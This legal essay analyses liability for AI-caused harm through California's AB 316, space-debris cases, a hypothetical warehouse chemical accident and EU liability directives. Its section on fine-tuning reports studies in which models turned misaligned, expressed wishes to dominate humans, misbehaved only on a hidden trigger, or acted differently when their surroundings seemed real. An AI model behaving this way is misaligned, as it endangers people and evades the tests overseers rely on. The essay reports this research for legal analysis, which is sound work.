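In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, was enacted by AB 316 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The three verbs correspond closely to the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer.

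In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Maggy Krell, the state assembly member behind AB 316, calls the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. It works alongside California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature (2025).

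Defendants keep their other defences. The full text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If the warehouse were in California, A could argue that it had no reason to expect anyone to use its model for chemicals. B could point to C's wrong stock labels, and C could point to the missing lock. None of them could avoid liability just by showing that nobody had told the system to mix the substances.

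The ban on arguing that "the system did it" may matter less than it seems, because a developer can still use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. The EU's Product Liability Directive is less open to this argument. Its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

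### Whether anyone can foresee unpredictable behaviour

Bratu and Freeland (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation for the Future* that theories of liability usually centre on what the defendant could foresee, but an AI system that learns from its surroundings may act in ways its designers never anticipated. Chatzipanagiotis expects the same problem in orbit, where a launching State may be unable to predict the result of the system's calculations. Kolt doubts whether the law should require foreseeability at all for AI agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

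Hilbert replies that it is enough for a company's decisions to have made that kind of harm a foreseeable risk, even if the company could not foresee the particular output. The law already treats people this way. A farmer who leaves a gate open beside a main road does not have to foresee which cow will wander out or which car will hit it.

The reply works well for the warehouse. Anyone designing a system to handle chemicals should expect that it might one day mix the wrong ones, even though nobody could have predicted that it would combine those two on that night. The reply also fits Anthropic's incidents. The company had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, though it had never tested that particular combination of misleading signals.

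Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how widely a court draws the category. Every developer could foresee "harm caused by AI", so using that category would in effect turn fault liability into strict liability. Nobody could foresee a category as narrow as "a mixture of these two substances after a misread label". A fair middle course is to describe the danger as a careful company would have in a risk assessment before the accident. For B, that description might be "the system brings incompatible chemicals together".

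A company that foresees a danger is careless only if it also fails to take a reasonable precaution against it. American courts sometimes compare the cost of the precaution with the loss it would probably prevent. Suppose the warehouse had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a €10 million accident, an expected loss of €10,000 a year. A mechanical lock that prevented half of such accidents would save €5,000 a year on average. By this calculation, leaving out the lock was careless if it cost €2,000 a year, but probably not if it cost €50,000.

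The company at fault is not always the one whose work produced the error. The system may have mixed the chemicals because A's model had learned something false in training. But if A had warned its customers that the model made mistakes about chemicals, and B had still sold the system without a cheap lock, B would be more to blame than A.

Sometimes nobody will be to blame. A may have given a clear warning, B may have fitted the lock, and C may have kept someone on duty all night. If the system still caused the accident in a way that none of them could reasonably have prevented, a fault rule would leave the neighbours to bear the whole €6 million.

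## Proving fault and cause

Even a clear definition of fault does little for a victim who cannot prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. Nobody has yet proved both for damage in orbit, and Article III of the Liability Convention has not led to an award in more than fifty years. Hertzfeld, in *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space*, expects that fault liability will rarely, if ever, compensate an operator who loses a satellite to debris from other people's collisions.

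### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

The satellite collision of 10 February 2009 should have been an easy case, because everyone knew which two satellites were involved. Iridium 33 carried telephone calls for Iridium, a private American company. Cosmos 2251, a Russian military communications satellite, had been out of control since about 1995. They collided at nearly right angles about 785 kilometres above northern Siberia, and by June 2012 the American tracking network had catalogued 2,201 pieces of debris from them.

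Only Iridium could have moved its satellite. Von der Dunk's *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind* (2010) reports that a spokesperson said the company could have done so if warned.

A public forecasting service predicted a close pass between the two satellites in each of its 14 reports that week. CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), an analysis by the website that publishes the forecasts, explains that nobody acted on them because nothing in the public data singled out this pass. The predicted miss was 117 metres on 6 February and more than a kilometre a day later. The last report, less than two hours before the collision, predicted 584 metres and ranked the pass 152nd in the list. Iridium's fleet had more than 1,000 predicted passes within 5 kilometres every week, and Iridium 33 alone had 10 to 15.

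Governments and operators had better data than the public service. The United States ran the best tracking network and was best placed to give a warning, but it operated neither satellite. Russia denied knowing that a collision was possible. The company that could have moved its satellite therefore lacked a reliable warning.

Von der Dunk points out that fault normally implies a choice. By that standard, the operator of the working satellite looks more blameworthy than the owner of the derelict one, a result he considers absurd. Blaming Russia for abandoning Cosmos 2251 seems more natural, but he finds no binding duty in the 1990s to remove a satellite or park it in an empty orbit. It is also unclear whether the satellite failed suddenly or its operators saw the failure coming. *Whose Mess is it, Anyway?* (Anand, 2024) cites the legal scholar Ram Jakhu's argument that lack of knowledge does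 not absolve a party of responsibility. That is fair for a State that could easily have known, but someone still has to prove that it could.

The identity of the launching States would also have complicated a claim. Iridium 33, the American satellite, was launched on a Russian rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, so Russia and Kazakhstan were both launching States. The United States may not have been one, because a company had ordered the launch and the American government never registered the satellite. Von der Dunk concludes that the Convention did not fit the collision, since Russia had launched both objects. His argument is strongest against a Russian claim. An American claim for Iridium's loss might have had a better chance, because Iridium was not a Russian company.

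Neither government filed a claim before the one-year deadline passed in February 2010. They had little to gain, since Russia had lost a defunct satellite and Iridium had a spare. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* adds that conflicting information and poor tracking data left both sides without enough evidence to show fault. Russia blamed Iridium for not moving its satellite, while Iridium maintained that it had no duty to do so even if it had known of the danger.

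### Debris that nobody can trace

On 24 July 1996 a piece of debris tore a 4.2-metre section off the stabilising boom of Cerise, a French military satellite. *CERISE*, a page by the satellite's builder, SSTL, calls it the first verified collision between two objects in space. NASA identified the debris as a fragment of the Ariane 1 rocket stage that had launched another French satellite, SPOT 1. According to FlightGlobal, the stage had exploded after its leftover propellant overheated, and the fragment was about a metre in size.

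Identifying the fragment did not give France a claim, because the rocket had taken off from French Guiana, which made France itself a launching State of the debris that hit its satellite.

Most debris is much harder to identify. Völkerrechtsblog puts the number of pieces larger than a centimetre at more than 1.1 million, while surveillance networks track fewer than 37,000 objects, about 3 per cent of that number. Even a tracked piece may have an unknown origin, because fragments from different launches collide and produce new ones. Late registration also makes official registers less useful. The treaty on registration sets no deadline, and Russia told the United Nations about Cosmos 2251 a year after its launch.

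The Convention does not specify a standard of proof. Some judges of the International Court of Justice have favoured a balance of probabilities for less grave claims, under which the claimant must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. This standard would help a claimant with imperfect tracking data, but not one with no data.

### Proposed remedies for orbit

One proposal would reverse the burden of proof, so that the launching State would have to show it had taken proper care. Perry doubts that governments would agree to amend the Convention in this way. The change would also be useless without a known defendant. In the 2009 case, Russia would have had to explain how it lost control of Cosmos 2251, and it might have met that burden by showing a sudden failure.

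A court or commission could instead treat breaking a guideline as fault, or at least as evidence of it. One of the United Nations' 2007 guidelines recommends reducing the risk that stored energy will break up a spacecraft after its mission. If a State ignored that advice today and its rocket stage exploded, as the one whose debris hit Cerise did, the claimant would not need experts to debate what reasonable care required.

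The guidelines are voluntary, and Hertzfeld thinks it is debatable whether ignoring them would breach the Outer Space Treaty. Wang, in *A Liability and Insurance Regime for Space Debris Mitigation*, notes that operators often do not follow them, which makes it harder to present them as normal care. This proposal is still the most practical one because a commission could adopt it without amending the Convention, but it does not address untraceable fragments.

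*Unidentified Orbital Debris* (Sundahl, 2000) proposes market-share liability for damage by unidentified debris. Each State would pay in proportion to its share of the debris problem. If such a fragment destroyed a €40 million satellite, and three States accounted for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the debris, they would pay €20 million, €12 million and €8 million.

The shares are hard to calculate. Perry suggests using the number and type of objects each State has launched, or its share of the identifiable debris, and he warns that a natural particle may have done the damage. If one such impact in ten was natural, the three States should owe only €36 million in total. Poonuganti (2023), in *It's Raining Rockets*, asks whether a State's share should include private launches and how often it would be recalculated. She also argues that smaller States might create more debris if they expect larger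 ones to pay. That would be a danger if shares stayed fixed, but if a State's share grew with every fragment it added, creating debris would cost it money. A share based on launches alone would treat careful and careless operators the same.

A common fund would compensate victims of unidentified fragments without a search for a defendant. Each launching State would pay in according to the debris it was likely to produce. Perry objects that nobody can predict at launch which satellite will break up, and that a State that has already paid has less reason to be careful. The fund would also start with decades of existing debris for which nobody had contributed. Operators could instead insure their own satellites and be paid promptly, but the polluters would pay nothing.

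Hertzfeld would replace fault with strict liability when debris hits uninvolved satellites. The only question would then be which country the object came from. This would have worked well for a third country's satellite hit by a known piece of Cosmos 2251, but claimants cannot prove the origin of the millions of unidentified fragments.

### What the warehouse's victims must prove

The victims of the warehouse accident have an advantage over satellite operators, because they can find out whose products were in the building. Market-share liability would therefore add little. American courts developed it for a drug that many companies sold in identical form, and AI models are not interchangeable in that way. The difficulty is determining how each of the three companies' work contributed to the system's decision.

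| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours against B, under the Product Liability Directive | B's system was defective and the defect caused the damage | B, and C for what happened on the night |
| Neighbours against A, under the Directive | A's base model was defective, made B's system defective, and so caused the damage | A, and B for how it used the model |
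| Neighbours or D against any of the three, for fault | That company made a careless choice, and the choice caused the damage | The company concerned |

A claimant alleging fault has to identify the faulty choice, such as A's use of false chemical data, B's failure to test after training, or C's decision to leave the site unattended. Hilbert sets out these layers clearly, but he lists proving fault inside an opaque model among the gaps in existing law.

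### Rerunning the accident

Investigators could try to find the cause by recreating the night in a simulator and changing one contribution at a time. They would feed the system's records, including the stock list, instructions and sensor readings, to different versions of the system. Each version needs thousands of runs, because the same model can act differently when given the same input.

The figures below are invented. The test starts with A's base model inside B's software, then adds B's fine-tuning, then replaces B's recommended settings with C's. The last two rows are further checks.

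| Model | Settings | Dangerous mixtures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | B's recommended settings | 10 |
| A's model after B's fine-tuning | B's recommended settings | 50 |
| A's model after B's fine-tuning | C's settings | 500 |
| A's base model | C's settings | 20 |
| Another developer's model after B's fine-tuning | C's settings | 50 |

Going by the first three rows, A's model accounts for 10 of the 500 failures, B's fine-tuning adds 40, and C's settings add 450. If a court divided the neighbours' €6 million in those proportions, A would pay €120,000, B €480,000 and C €5.4 million.

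But the result depends on the order of the steps. If investigators add C's settings before B's fine-tuning, the number of failures rises from 10 to 20 and then to 500. C adds only 10 failures and B adds 480, so C would pay €120,000 and B €5.76 million for the same accident. Most of the danger comes from combining B's fine-tuning with C's settings, and each calculation assigns it to the company whose change was added last.

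A method from game theory, averaging the results of the two orders, would give B 52 per cent, C 46 per cent and A 2 per cent. This split looks fairer, but A's share is still misleading because both calculations start with A's model already in place. In the last row, another developer's model replaces A's and failures fall from 500 to 50, so something in A's model made the combination much worse.

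Taking away any one contribution would have prevented most of the failures:

- Without B's fine-tuning, there would have been 96 per cent fewer.
- With B's recommended settings instead of C's, there would have been 90 per cent fewer.
- With another developer's model, there would also have been 90 per cent fewer.

These percentages add up to 276, so they cannot serve as shares of the cost. They do establish causation, because on a balance of probabilities the accident would not have happened without A's particular model, without B's fine-tuning, or without C's settings. That supports making every company whose contribution was defective or careless liable for the whole loss. To divide the loss among them, a court has to compare how badly each behaved, which the test cannot measure. C's settings may have been ordinary, in which case B should have designed for them.

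The test also has practical limits. Rare failures produce noisy counts, so the 10 failures in the first row could easily have been 5 or 18 by chance. The simulator may leave out a detail that contributed to the failure. Anthropic's replays of its security incidents showed that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on signs that its surroundings are real. The test also requires that someone kept the exact model version and settings from that night, and that A and B let an expert use them.

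### How far fine-tuning changes a model

Research suggests that fine-tuning usually affects a model's safety, so a court has less reason to start by suspecting A, though this does not show that A is blameless.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When the model was then asked eight selected questions on unrelated subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers did things like express a wish to dominate humans or offer dangerous advice. The original model never gave such answers. On a wider set of 48 questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a class.

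In the warehouse case, B could therefore introduce a danger through training examples that have nothing to do with chemicals. A court could not clear B just by finding no mistakes about storage in its training data.

B can also use the same study against A. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a later model, so similar training was much more harmful to one base model than to another. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined the internal workings of affected models. They found that bad fine-tuning strengthened a pattern that the original training had already created, partly from text about morally dubious characters. This suggests that B's fine-tuning brings out a tendency already present in A's model.

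Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Because the repair is so small, it is easier to call B careless for not testing and correcting its model, but B has to notice the problem first. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and those models misbehaved on other tasks only when the trigger was present. If something in C's stock descriptions worked like such a trigger, B's ordinary tests could have missed it.

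Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of instructions raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent on their test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could produce surprisingly different safety results. B might therefore follow the same procedure twice and get one model that is more dangerous than the other.

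These experiments mostly measured answers to written questions, not decisions in a warehouse, so they cannot show what caused this accident. They are better evidence of what a careful company should know. Since 2023 at the latest, fine-tuners have had reason to expect that their training may damage safety, even when the data look harmless. The fairest charge against B is usually that it failed to test the finished system. The fairest charge against A is that it knew its model was fragile and did not warn B, or that it ran the fine-tuning on its own servers and did not check the result. A developer that only published its weights could have warned B but could not have checked the result.

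### Disclosure and presumptions under the Directive

The Product Liability Directive helps individuals prove their claims in two ways, one of which is disclosure of evidence. Under Article 9, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it consists of very long system records. Defendants can request evidence from claimants on similar terms.

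Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds several presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

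If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. It must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it despite disclosure, for example because the product is technically complex. The preamble gives AI systems as an example of complex products, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

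The neighbours' case against B now looks strong. A warehouse system that mixes two incompatible chemicals during normal operation has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, and burns and damaged homes are typical results, so B would have to prove otherwise.

The case against A is harder to prove, which matters because A may be the only solvent company on the Directive's list. A malfunction of the whole system does not show that the base model was defective. The neighbours would probably have to rely on the rule for complex products, which requires some evidence that a defect in the model was likely. In the invented test, failures fell from 500 to 50 when another developer's model was used. That would be good evidence, but A could reply that its model was as safe as people were entitled to expect and did not suit B's training.

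It is uncertain whether the neighbours can get such a test. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the preamble extends this to documents that a company must create by compiling or sorting what it has. Running 50,000 new simulations goes beyond compiling or sorting. A court could appoint an expert under national rules, but the expert would still need access to the models. Legislators could remove the doubt by extending the duty of disclosure to include supervised access to the model itself.

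### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Articles 9 and 10 apply only to claims under the Product Liability Directive, so they do not help D, the bakery, or a neighbour who sues C for carelessness. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault claims, the AI Liability Directive, which companies as well as individuals could have used.

Under the main provision, a court would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output if the claimant proved that the company had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. The company could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

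For example, if C had broken a legal duty to supervise the system, D would have had to prove the breach, but not how a person on the night shift would have changed the decision. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems. If a company disobeyed, courts would have presumed that it had broken its duty.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. The debate reopened after incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. In a plenary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when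 a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative", and she wants a law that also covers testing and development.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the same about risks from autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin that month. The split does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir that Axel Voss was among the members pointing to gaps in the law. Voss is also centre-right and had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive.

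Kokalari has a point that another law would add to a long list, and national courts can already hear fault claims. But the AI Act cannot replace liability rules, because it does not compensate anyone. The better criticism of reviving the 2022 text is that it would achieve too little, since it gave claimants only modest help in proving causation and D's hardest task would be to show which company had been careless.

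### Logs and the remaining gaps

Every legal rule that makes proof easier depends on someone having kept records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, and those rules may not cover the warehouse system.

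C could therefore delete its logs after a month without breaking the Act. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive would not help, because a company cannot disclose what it no longer has and C is not a defendant under the Directive. The neighbours would quickly have to ask a court for an order under national law to preserve the evidence. A duty to keep logs longer for any system that controls dangerous materials would cost little, and six months is short for a victim who does not yet know that an AI system was running the site.

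Keeping the model is just as important. Developers replace their models often, and a lawsuit may start two years after an accident. If A has deleted the version that was running that night, nobody can repeat the test. A legislature could require developers to preserve any version involved in a serious accident, as investigators keep the wreckage of an aircraft.

Fault-based claims would still be the weakest. EU law gives D no right to see A's or B's records and no presumption in its favour. National procedure varies, and German courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the typical course of events, but few judges have seen enough AI accidents to know what is typical. D can protect itself against C by writing a right to the logs into its storage contract. It has no contract with A or B, so it could get their evidence only through a court.
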